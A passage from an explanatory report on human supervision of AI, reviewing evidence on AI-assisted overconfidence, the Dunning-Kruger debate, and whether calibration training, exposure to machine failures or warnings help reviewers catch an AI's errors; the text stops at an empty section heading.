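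However, the experiment had no group without advice, so confidence might have fallen anyway when people had to reconsider their predictions. The AI also never agreed with anyone, so the experiment can't show whether agreement makes people overconfident. That would be useful to know because many of the AI errors that clinicians miss are ones they had also made themselves.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also measured people's confidence in a single prediction, which is different from confidence in their skill. Someone could doubt her answer after rejecting the AI's and still think she is good at the task and doesn't need the AI's help.

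### Koch's decoupling theory

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, independent researcher Christopher Koch (2026) tries to fit much of this evidence into one theory. Koch argues that AI separates four things that normally go together: the quality of people's work, their understanding of it, their view of their own ability, and their calibration, or how well their confidence matches the facts. With AI, a novice can hand in work that looks like an expert's without understanding any more than before. Koch calls this "decoupling" and rejects the popular idea that AI simply amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. Koch expects people's work to improve much more than their understanding, their self-assessment to follow the quality of the work, and their calibration to get worse or stay the same.

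AI can improve people's work without improving their understanding. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, some of whom practised maths with an AI tutor. Students who used a basic version of the tutor did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later test without AI. A version designed to protect learning raised practice scores even more and avoided much of the later harm.

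The claim about self-assessment has much less support. Koch relies heavily on Fernandes and colleagues but doesn't mention that people without AI overestimated their scores just as much. AI users' guesses rose along with their output, but they should have, since they were guessing how many problems they had solved with the AI. A better test is how well participants thought they could do alone. Before the first study's problems, they guessed on average that they would solve 11.64 of the 20 without AI. After about 40 minutes of producing better answers with ChatGPT, their average guess was almost unchanged, at 11.61.

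*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes even closer to testing the theory. After practising with or without AI, 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six problems. On average, every group predicted too low a score. People who had practised without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points and those who had used AI in the ordinary way by 0.53. Practising with AI may therefore have made people underestimate themselves slightly less, but the differences among the five groups were not significant. Resolution didn't differ significantly either.

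These sessions were short, and months of AI-assisted work might have a larger effect. There is some reason to expect this, because earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. But the results so far can be explained without Koch's theory. People overestimate their scores on hard tests with or without AI, they often think an AI is more accurate than it is, and good work no longer proves understanding. It also seems that only an improvement in calibration could refute the prediction that it will get worse or stay the same.

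### Answering with AI and supervising it

Most of these people were answering questions with an AI's help rather than supervising it. Someone who wants an answer may sensibly accept the AI's, whereas a supervisor has to find the answers that are wrong. People who are overconfident in their AI-assisted answers aren't necessarily overconfident in how well they check an AI's work.

Two people who take the logic test with ChatGPT, which gets about 14 of the 20 problems right, could both score 14 and guess 17 for different reasons. The first copies every answer and thinks ChatGPT gets 17 right, so he trusts the AI too much. The second knows it gets 14 right but believes she corrected three of its six mistakes, so she has too much confidence in her checking. Telling the first how often ChatGPT is wrong would correct his estimate, but the second already knows that and needs to find out how many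 of its mistakes she misses.

Most participants in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues seem to have been more like the first person. On average, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, slightly more than the 16.5 they thought they had solved with its help. (A few people evidently entered impossible scores for ChatGPT, but the same pattern appears in the groups whose figures look sound.) So they didn't claim to have done better than the AI, and they hadn't, since they averaged 13.0 and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. When the researchers asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

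The small maths study by Hümmer and colleagues came closer to measuring people's confidence in their ability to check answers. About 69% of people thought they could prove that their AI-assisted answer to the hardest problem was right, but only 48% of the answers were right. The study had no group working without AI, so it could not show whether using AI had made anyone overconfident.

Working with AI may affect which cases supervisors refer to others, as well as which they approve. A reviewer who says "I don't know" can send a case to a specialist. In the last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does on many reviewers' screens. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the AI. If reviewers react the same way, some of the errors they miss will be in cases they would otherwise have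 sent to a specialist.

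## Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real, and how much weight should it carry?

People who do worst on a test usually overestimate their results the most, so in that sense the Dunning-Kruger effect is real. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about the cause, and most of the pattern can arise even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own performance. The popular version, in which incompetent people are more confident than experts, doesn't fit even the original data. Anyone choosing people to check an AI's work can mostly ignore the dispute, because they can measure how many errors each candidate catches.

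### Jokes, grammar and card problems

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell University students in four studies. In the first, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and Kruger and Dunning scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then ranked their own ability to recognise what is funny against that of other Cornell students, from 0 (bottom) to 99 (top). The lowest-scoring quarter averaged the 12th percentile of the group but put themselves at the 58th.

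The other three studies used questions with definite right answers, and students guessed how their test score ranked.

| Test | Students | Lowest quarter: actual rank | Lowest quarter: guess | Top quarter: actual rank | Top quarter: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 89th | 70th |
| Card problems | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 90th | 79th |

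All these guesses are about people's own performance on a task, so they come closest to skill confidence. In the logic study, students as a whole showed overplacement but hardly any overestimation (they guessed they had 13.3 of 20 answers right and actually had 12.9). The lowest-scoring quarter showed both, guessing 14.2 when they had 9.6.

Kruger and Dunning attribute the effect to a dual burden on unskilled people. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write faulty sentences and needs those same rules to notice the faults. Two experiments tested this idea.

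In one follow-up, the top and bottom quarters of students from the grammar study came back several weeks later and marked five other students' tests. The weak students' marks were off by about 3.5 points per test out of 20, and the strong students' by about 1.8. After seeing the other tests, strong students raised their guesses about their own rank, but weak students didn't lower theirs. This is the part of the research most like supervision, because the students were checking somebody else's work. It measured how well they marked, but nobody asked them how good they thought they were at marking.

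The other experiment used ten versions of a well-known card problem. One might show cards marked A, 7, B and 4, with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student chooses which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, but many people choose A and 7. The lowest-scoring quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5.

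Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of the students a short lesson in this kind of logic and the other half an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students marked each of their earlier answers right or wrong and guessed their score again. Low scorers who had taken the lesson cut their guess from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

Participants were assigned to the lesson at random, so luck in the original test can't explain this difference. The difference is good evidence that teaching people a skill can show them their past mistakes. But the card problems are unusual. People who get nearly all of them wrong and still think they solved half are probably following a wrong rule, and the lesson replaced it with the right one. On many other tasks, people know they are unsure.

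Kruger and Dunning also report that the lesson worked by making students better at marking their own answers. For the lowest quarter, this is nearly true by definition. A student who solved none of ten problems but claims to have solved six has marked six answers wrongly and four correctly. Her marking score is ten minus the score she claims, so it can't independently explain why she claims too much.

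### One name for three claims

People use the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" for at least three claims. The first is the pattern that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most. The second is the dual-burden explanation, that people who lack a skill also lack the means to see their errors. The third is the popular belief, a stronger claim that incompetent people are more confident than experts.

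All four of the original studies measured the pattern, and the marking and training experiments tested the explanation. The results don't support the popular belief that the least skilled people are the most confident, although Kruger and Dunning quote Charles Darwin's remark that ignorance "more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge". In every row of the table, the top quarter ranked themselves higher than the lowest quarter did. The closest to an exception was the number of right answers in the logic study, where the lowest quarter guessed 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0. The groups had 11 and 13 people, so the 0.2 gap isn't meaningful.

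### If everyone guessed the 65th percentile

The pattern would appear even if nobody had any idea how they had done. Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, because most people think they are a bit better than average. The lowest quarter's actual average is the 12.5th percentile, and the top quarter's is the 87.5th. The last column shows what happens if the test feels so hard that everyone guesses the 35th percentile instead.

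| Quarter | Average actual percentile | Error if everyone guesses 65 | Error if everyone guesses 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | +52.5 | +22.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | +27.5 | −2.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | +2.5 | −27.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | −22.5 | −52.5 |

In the column for 65, the weakest people seem very overconfident and the strongest seem modest, although all of them know equally little about their own performance. The results of Kruger and Dunning's logic study were similar. The bottom and top quarters guessed the 62nd and 68th percentiles, and students' guesses barely correlated with their scores.

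Noisy test scores can also produce some of the pattern. Some people score in the lowest quarter through bad luck and are more skilled than their scores suggest. Suppose luck accounts for half the variance in scores and everyone knows their true skill perfectly. The lowest quarter would then place themselves at about the 24th percentile on average and appear to overestimate by about 12 points. The top quarter would appear to underestimate by the same amount. So noise alone produces an effect that is symmetrical and much smaller than the one in the original studies.

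Psychologists call both processes regression to the mean. According to Replication Index, a website on research methods, this label has caused a lot of confusion in the debate. The distinction matters because a researcher can remove the effect of noisy scores and still be left with people who are all guessing.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that the ends of the scale matter, because someone who scores near zero can hardly underestimate their score and someone with full marks can't overestimate it.

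### Regression, difficulty and a $100 prize

Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They accepted that some regression was inevitable, but argued that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters misjudge themselves equally, whereas the bottom quarter misjudged themselves by much more. Joachim Krueger (not the Kruger of the effect) and Ross Mueller responded in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They repeated the research and argued that regression, combined with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, would produce this difference. When they statistically removed either factor, the difference disappeared. They also tested several variables that might have explained the link between low skill and overestimation, and none did.

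In 2006 Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman had people take easy or hard versions of tasks such as trivia quizzes and word games and then rank themselves. Their guesses depended far more on how hard the task was than on how well they had done. After easy tasks, the weakest performers were grossly overconfident. After hard ones, everyone ranked themselves low, so the weakest looked accurate and the strongest badly underrated themselves, much as in the column for 35. This also fits Moore and Healy's finding that people place themselves too low on hard tasks. If low skill always caused the worst self-assessment, the weakest performers should have been the least accurate on both easy and hard tasks.

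Dunning, Kruger and three others replied to both critiques. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, left the laboratory for tasks that people had chosen to do. They asked 124 students to guess their results in a psychology exam, and used a second exam five weeks later to estimate how noisy the scores were. Ranks in the two exams correlated at 0.52, so there was a good deal of noise. They then corrected the slope, which is how much people's guesses rise for each extra point of actual performance:

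corrected slope = observed slope / reliability of the test

The correction cut the lowest quarter's overestimate from 49 percentile points to about 44. In raw scores, it fell from 8.4 to 7.2 points out of 40. At a university debating tournament, the weakest quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had actually won 22%. Correcting the judges' scores for noise made little difference either.

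These results rule out noisy scores as the main cause, but they don't rule out that everyone is guessing without regard to their skill. If everyone guesses the 65th percentile, the observed slope is zero, and dividing it by any reliability leaves it at zero. The correction would therefore leave the lowest quarter's 52.5-point overestimate unchanged, even though the unskilled would be no worse than anyone else at judging their own skill.

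Ehrlinger and colleagues also tested whether people were just boasting. They offered students $100 for guessing their exact score on a logic test, and nobody won it. The offer made no significant difference to accuracy, so people apparently don't know their scores even when they badly want to. This applies to both strong and weak performers, as one would expect if everybody is guessing.

Their reply to Burson and colleagues is more convincing. The exam was fairly hard, and students averaged 71% overall and 56% in the lowest quarter, yet the weakest students still misjudged themselves most. That pattern may be the more common one outside the laboratory, because people probably feel reasonably competent at things they do regularly. But a hard test doesn't always feel hard, since the students who solved almost none of the card problems thought they had solved more than half.

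### Random numbers, earlier grades and scattered guesses

Edward Nuhfer and colleagues published critiques of the effect in 2016 and 2017. The first used random numbers to show how noise affects the usual graphs of self-assessment. The team also counted how many individual students misjudged themselves, which quartile averages don't show. One team member wrote in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well, and 3.9% significantly underestimated it. That leaves about one in six who significantly overestimated it.

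Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, objects that the team discarded much of the detail by sorting people into crude groups, such as those more or less than 20 points overconfident. The objection is fair, but it doesn't change the main lesson, which is that an average overestimate among weak performers can hide many people who judge themselves well enough. Still, overestimators seem to have outnumbered underestimators among the unskilled by about four to one, so the tendency to overestimate remains.

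Jan Feld, Jan Sauermann and Andries de Grip dealt with noisy scores more directly in 2017. They asked economics students to estimate their exam results but sorted the students by their grades in earlier courses, so bad luck in the exam couldn't put anyone in the low-skill group. Dunning reports that the effect became somewhat smaller but survived "quite well". The design still can't show why weak students overestimate, since they would also do so if everyone made the same optimistic guess.

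Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried to test the explanation in 2020 by comparing people's estimates of their own intelligence with test results. If unskilled people have less insight, their estimates should scatter more widely around the overall trend than those of skilled people. They found about the same amount of scatter at every level of intelligence and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this result probably came from how they had recoded people's answers. The test could also miss a shared error, because if all the unskilled people overestimated themselves by the same amount, their estimates would scatter very little, however wrong they were.

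### A weaker sense of which answers are right

*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) provides the best statistical support for the explanation. They modelled how a sensible person would estimate her own score from her prior beliefs about her ability and her sense of whether each answer was right. The pattern could arise because people rely on their prior beliefs, because low performers are worse at judging which answers are right, or both.

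A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose two people each judge correctly, 80% of the time, whether their own answers are right. The one who got 20% of the questions right will recognise most of her right answers but mistake a fifth of her wrong answers for right ones, so she will think she got 32%. The one who got 80% right will think she got 68%. The first overestimates her score by 12 points and the second underestimates hers by 12, even though they judge their answers equally well. If the weaker person judges her answers correctly only 60% of the time, she will think she got 44% right, and her overestimate doubles to 24 points.

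Jansen and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in two studies, using quizzes on logic and grammar. Dunning reports that each study had more than 3,500 participants. The best-fitting model assumed that low performers judge their own answers less accurately, as Kruger and Dunning had proposed.

A later experiment in Edinburgh suggests a narrower reading of this result, which seems to favor the dual-burden explanation. For *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues published their plan before collecting data. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to measure skill, then 90 more with a confidence rating from 1 to 4 after each answer. At the end, participants estimated their score and rank on the 90 puzzles. Because skill was measured on a separate set of puzzles, luck in the main test couldn't create the pattern.

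Weaker people still overestimated their rank more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and error in their guesses. If everyone had guessed the same rank, the correlation would have been −0.75, because scores on the two sets of puzzles correlated at 0.75. People therefore knew something about their own skill, and this made the pattern weaker than it would have been if they had known nothing.

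McIntosh and colleagues used meta-*d*′, described earlier, to measure how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Weak performers scored lower, as Jansen and colleagues would expect. But the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′, which measures how well people use the evidence they have, had no clear relation to skill. Weak performers could judge their answers about as well as their limited understanding of the puzzles allowed.

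They were also less confident than strong performers. The weakest gave an average rating of about 2.3, roughly what the strongest gave when they were wrong. McIntosh and colleagues call this appropriately humble. A defender of the explanation could reply that people who score barely above chance should rate their confidence closer to 1. We can't tell from the ratings who is right, because the points on the four-point scale don't correspond to percentages. But the ratings do contradict the popular belief, because confidence rose with skill.

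McIntosh and colleagues also estimated what produced the pattern. Almost all of it came through people's scores, while differences in confidence and insight slightly reduced it. The scores were bound to matter somewhat, because the researchers subtracted them from people's guesses to calculate the errors. The finding that differences in insight did not add to the pattern is more informative. They also report that a model without any measure of insight fitted overwhelmingly better, but that comparison deserves little weight because a model with fewer variables has less to account for.

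Both research teams therefore agree that low performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. Jansen and colleagues treat this as support for Kruger and Dunning, whereas McIntosh and colleagues see it as an ordinary result of knowing less about the task and say it doesn't drive the overestimates. The two teams used different tasks and models, so poor insight may still contribute more to the overestimates in some fields than in others.

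### Wrong rules

Dunning's 2022 article was a reply to *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, by Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala in The Psychologist. They objected that the usual studies use the same scores both to rank people and to measure their errors. Besides the research by Feld and Jansen, Dunning cites studies that don't compare quarters. In one, 36 of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients failed the test, but only three of those who failed realised it before watching a video of themselves, compared with 17 afterwards.

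That is worrying for future patients, but it can't show that the students who failed had less insight than the others. If all 95 had assumed they would pass, those who failed would have been wrong and those who passed would have been right.

Dunning's example from finance is better evidence of a psychological cause. The question is how much £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. The answer is £265, but some people think the money grows by £5 every year and confidently answer £200. Dunning argues that the effect is strongest when people hold a mistaken theory like this one. People without any theory are more likely to realise they don't know. McIntosh and colleagues reject the dual-burden explanation in general, but agree that people following a wrong rule can be both incompetent and very confident.

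This could matter a lot for supervisors. A reviewer who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together will confidently approve a prescription in which an AI makes the same mistake. Rechecking the approvals she is least sure of wouldn't catch the error.

Dunning also points out that the pattern of misjudgment is real whatever its cause. Among more than 1,100 medical students, those who earned a D+ or lower on their final exam expected, on average, a B−. A hospital should care about that even if regression explains all of it, though the cause still matters to anyone who wants to change the pattern.

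More recent research hasn't settled the debate. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) tested creative thinking in two samples of 425 and 317 people. They used both the classic quartile comparison and newer statistical methods, and found no strong support for the effect. Koch, writing about AI in 2026, still describes the effect's interpretation and measurement as debated.

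### How to weigh a contested finding

A manager or policymaker can't wait for psychologists to agree. Four questions help to decide how much a disputed finding like this should count:

1. Which claim does the argument actually use?
2. Does that claim survive correction for noise?
3. How large is the effect after the correction?
4. Would the decision change if the claim were false?

The evidence supports the pattern on the middle two questions. The pattern remained when Feld and McIntosh sorted people by separate measures of skill, and the correction in the exam study removed only about a tenth of the overestimate. The evidence for the dual-burden explanation is weaker. Low performers do have a weaker sense of which answers are right, but how much of their overestimation this causes is uncertain, and the Edinburgh experiment suggests very little. The popular belief is wrong about the direction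 of the relationship, because confidence tends to rise with skill.

Asking which claim an argument uses exposes many weak arguments about AI. He and colleagues' results, for example, concern the pattern, so they can't show that weak performers are blind to their errors. Horowitz and Kahn's account of people who know just enough about AI to trust it is closer to the popular belief. The flatter gradient among ChatGPT users is a change in the pattern, so it can't show that AI gave weak performers more insight.

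### Choosing reviewers

Suppose a company has 20 candidates for five jobs checking contracts drafted by an AI. It could ask them to rate their own skill, or it could give them contracts with known errors and count how many they catch. If the dual-burden explanation is right, the weakest candidates can't see how weak they are, so self-ratings will be least reliable for the people the company most needs to screen out. If everyone is mostly guessing, nobody's self-rating is worth much. The company should run the test either way.

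The Edinburgh data allow a rough comparison between testing people and asking them to rate themselves. Scores on the 48 early puzzles correlated at 0.73 with scores on the later ones. People's estimates of their rank correlated at only 0.43 with the later scores, even though they had just finished the puzzles they were judging. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter by early test score would average about 0.93 standard deviations above the mean on the later puzzles, and the top quarter by self-rating about 0.55. These figures come from visual puzzles, so they won't apply exactly to contracts, but job candidates have more reason to exaggerate than volunteers in an experiment, which would probably widen the gap.

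The company shouldn't reject candidates for being confident, though. In the same data, people who rated themselves higher did better on average, so a high self-rating is weak evidence of skill, not the warning sign that the popular belief implies.

The test should also measure how well candidates check work rather than how well they do the task themselves. Kruger and Dunning expected their explanation to apply mainly where knowing what is right is enough to do it, as in grammar or logic. They point out that basketball coaches can understand the game very well without being able to dunk. Someone who couldn't write a program may still be able to run it and see that it gives the wrong total, but a company that tested only whether candidates could write the program would reject her. The test should also count false corrections.

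Weak performers overestimate themselves in medicine, among other fields, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a 2023 review. A hospital can't tell from this which of the doctors who volunteer to supervise an AI are weak, but it can find out by testing how often each one catches the AI's errors. Once it has those results, the review's finding gives it almost no further reason to distrust a volunteer.

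The cause of overconfidence matters more after hiring. If reviewers overestimate themselves because they don't understand the contracts, telling them they missed four errors out of ten may lower their confidence without helping them find the next one. They would need to learn contract law. If they understand the contracts but have never found out how many errors they miss, feedback on their detection rate is a cheaper remedy than legal training.

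## Does calibration training make better supervisors?

Calibration training can quickly bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps supervisors catch more of an AI's errors. When researchers calibrated participants' confidence in their own judgment before having them work with an AI, the participants rejected fewer of its right answers but accepted about as many of its wrong ones. Training has improved error detection mainly when it taught people how the machine fails.

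### How the training works

A trainee answers a question, states the probability that her answer is right, and then learns the correct answer. After a batch of questions, she sees how often she was right at each level of confidence. If she was right only 70% of the time when she said 90%, she can say 70% when she feels that sure in the next batch.

Trainers often give her a Brier score as well, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Each answer scores

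(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Her score is the average over all her answers, and lower is better. An answer she gives at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Trainees get the best expected score by stating their true confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse.

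The Brier score combines calibration and resolution, so trainees with similar scores can need to learn different things. Reviewers A and B from the earlier example each got seven of ten judgments right. A was 70% sure every time, while B was 95% sure of each right judgment and 85% sure of each wrong one. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.22, but B has much more to gain from training. If these were yes-or-no questions and B noticed that every judgment at 85% had been wrong, B could reverse those three and get all ten right. A is already well calibrated and can improve only by learning to recognise which judgments are wrong.

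### Results outside AI

People quickly learn to be better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had similar results. Most people probably just learned to lower their estimates, and needed only 200 judgments to do so.

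Calibration skill didn't transfer well to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. A company that wants well-calibrated contract reviewers should train them on contracts, because a general quiz may not help.

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. When they give a 30% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 30% of those days. Racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are also very well calibrated, and all three groups find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. They are also experts, so we can't attribute their calibration to feedback alone.

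The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, tested training on harder questions about world politics. It gave some of its forecasters less than an hour of instruction, including advice to start from how often similar events had happened before. Over four years, their Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters. That is a good result for so little training, but the instruction taught people how to forecast as well as how confident to be, so some of the gain probably came from better reasoning.

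A supervisor needs to know which answers are wrong, and feedback on confidence may not teach that. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two kinds of feedback. Performance feedback told people how well their confidence matched their results, and it reduced their overconfidence. Environmental feedback taught them about the subject itself, and this, rather than performance feedback, improved their discrimination (also called resolution). For someone checking an AI's legal citations, performance feedback would be "you were 90% sure and right 70% of the time", and environmental feedback would be a lesson in what invented citations look like.

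Researchers have also tried to train resolution directly. In 2019 Jason Carpenter and colleagues rewarded one group for confidence ratings that matched their accuracy on a visual task, and another group for accuracy alone. The first group became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones in their ratings, even on a memory task they hadn't trained on. But in 2022 Martin Rouy and colleagues pointed out that the first session had offered no reward and the instructions for the confidence scale didn't match the reward scheme. When they repeated the experiment without these flaws, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. So it is doubtful whether people can learn better resolution without learning more about the task.

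### Calibrating people before they work with an AI

*Are You Really Sure?* is the most direct test of calibration training for people who use AI. Participants read short profiles with details such as a person's age, education and job, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also stated how sure they were of each judgment, which measures skill confidence case by case.

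The researchers first compared three methods on 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before they stated their confidence. Another group could bet up to ten coins on each answer. The third group did 20 practice cases. After each case, they learned whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a summary of their calibration. Explaining why an answer might be wrong and practising with feedback both improved calibration compared with no training, but betting did not. All three groups also gave more accurate answers than people without training.

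Participants were poor judges of whether they needed the training. Those who received none rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two best-calibrated groups rated theirs. An employer who offers calibration training only to reviewers who ask for it might miss the people who need it most.

The researchers then gave the feedback training to 57 people and no training to another 60. Everyone worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. The trained people's confidence in their own skill was better calibrated, and they rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, but they didn't accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones. The study therefore didn't show that the training improved error detection.

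The trained participants more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This worked well when the AI was confident in its right answers and unsure of its wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was misleading, trained people made more errors than untrained people.

We can't learn much from the experiment about errors that an AI makes with high confidence, which are probably the hardest for a supervisor to catch. In the 20 cases the researchers chose for this task, the AI made four errors at low confidence and only one at high confidence. In six other cases it was right at low confidence. So in most of the cases where its confidence was misleading, the risk was that a supervisor would change a correct answer.

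Part of the benefit may simply have come from learning about incomes, since the trained group had seen the right answers to 20 practice cases. They were already more accurate than the untrained group before seeing the AI's answers.

### Practice with a machine that fails

Trainees can also learn about the machine they will supervise. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the tank levels and gas flows themselves, but had other tasks to do at the same time.

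The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it failed to report two out of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected the faults. For the others, the aid worked perfectly in training. In the test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| In the test | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed alarms in training |
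|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute while all seemed well | 14 | 19 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

Seeing the aid fail made students check more, and only about two of eleven overlooked the first silent fault, compared with about eight of the ten who had only been warned. With groups this small, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. By the second silent fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others, perhaps because they had learned the same lesson from the first. If so, the main benefit of the training was that students learned the lesson where no harm could result, which matters a lot if the first real failure could kill someone.

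The training did not reduce the other kind of error, following a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students did so, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system any more closely when no alarm was showing. Trainees apparently learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. A programmer who has practised finding faulty lines in an AI's code may therefore be no better at noticing that the AI left out a security check.

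In these experiments, training reduced some errors when people had seen similar ones before. This qualifies the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But neither experiment measured how good the students thought they were at checking, so we don't know whether the training made them less overconfident or only showed them where to look.

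A badly chosen set of failures can mislead trainees. In *To Err Is AI!*, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right in eight cases out of ten. Most of them did a debugging exercise between two batches of ten reviews. They examined eight of the AI's answers, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and learned whether each answer was right. The researchers hoped the exercise would teach participants when to trust the AI.

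The calibration exercise did not make participants better supervisors. Before it, they already thought the AI was right in only about six cases out of ten, and their estimates did not improve. Afterwards, they switched to the AI's answer less often, even when the AI was right and they had been wrong (30% of the time, compared with 38% before). They were no better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong (61%, compared with 64% before), and their overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

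The AI was wrong in half of the debugging cases but only a fifth of the others, so people who already underrated it had more reason to. However, the changes didn't differ significantly from those in a group that did the same eight cases without feedback. The study took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may have caused some of the decline. Either way, a trainer who shows many failures should tell trainees how often the AI really fails.

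### Warnings

A warning takes much less time than a training session. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants classified imaginary tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A supposed AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60/40 or 40/60 mix of colours.

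| Experiment | What participants were told about the AI | Share of the AI's errors they missed |
|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| Second (198 people) | nothing about errors | 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| Third (243 people) | nothing about errors | 35% |
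| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |

A general warning cut missed errors by nearly half in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right, but the two wordings didn't differ significantly in the first experiment. Warnings seem worth giving because they take almost no effort, but an employer shouldn't count on them to work.

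The third experiment also had a group who classified the samples without AI. They got only 4% of the same kind of sample wrong, so the people with AI were capable of spotting most of the errors they missed. The people with AI also didn't greatly overrate it on average. More than 80% said they had noticed it making mistakes, and these people estimated its error rate at about 20%, when it was 17%. A group's trust in an AI can therefore be fairly well calibrated on average even when its members miss a third of the AI's errors. Individual differences in trust may matter more, since people who missed more errors tended to think the AI was more accurate.

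Some participants kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

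### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People can learn a lot about an AI if they find out every time whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual question, along with the AI's confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. The dots in the display gave no clue, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant. After each of the 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

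One group had an overconfident AI, whose confidence was typically around 50% when it was wrong and close to 90% when it was right. These people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so the feedback changed how they interpreted the AI's confidence. People with an underconfident AI learned just as well. When the researchers made the AI more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

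A real supervisor would find this much harder. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer would have to check about 2,500 outputs to see that many errors, and somebody would have to tell her which outputs were wrong. The AI's confidence was also an unusually good signal, since someone who interpreted it perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. The experiment is still encouraging because it shows that people can get better at catching an AI's errors by getting feedback about the AI, even if they learn nothing new about the task.

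### From doubt to a second look

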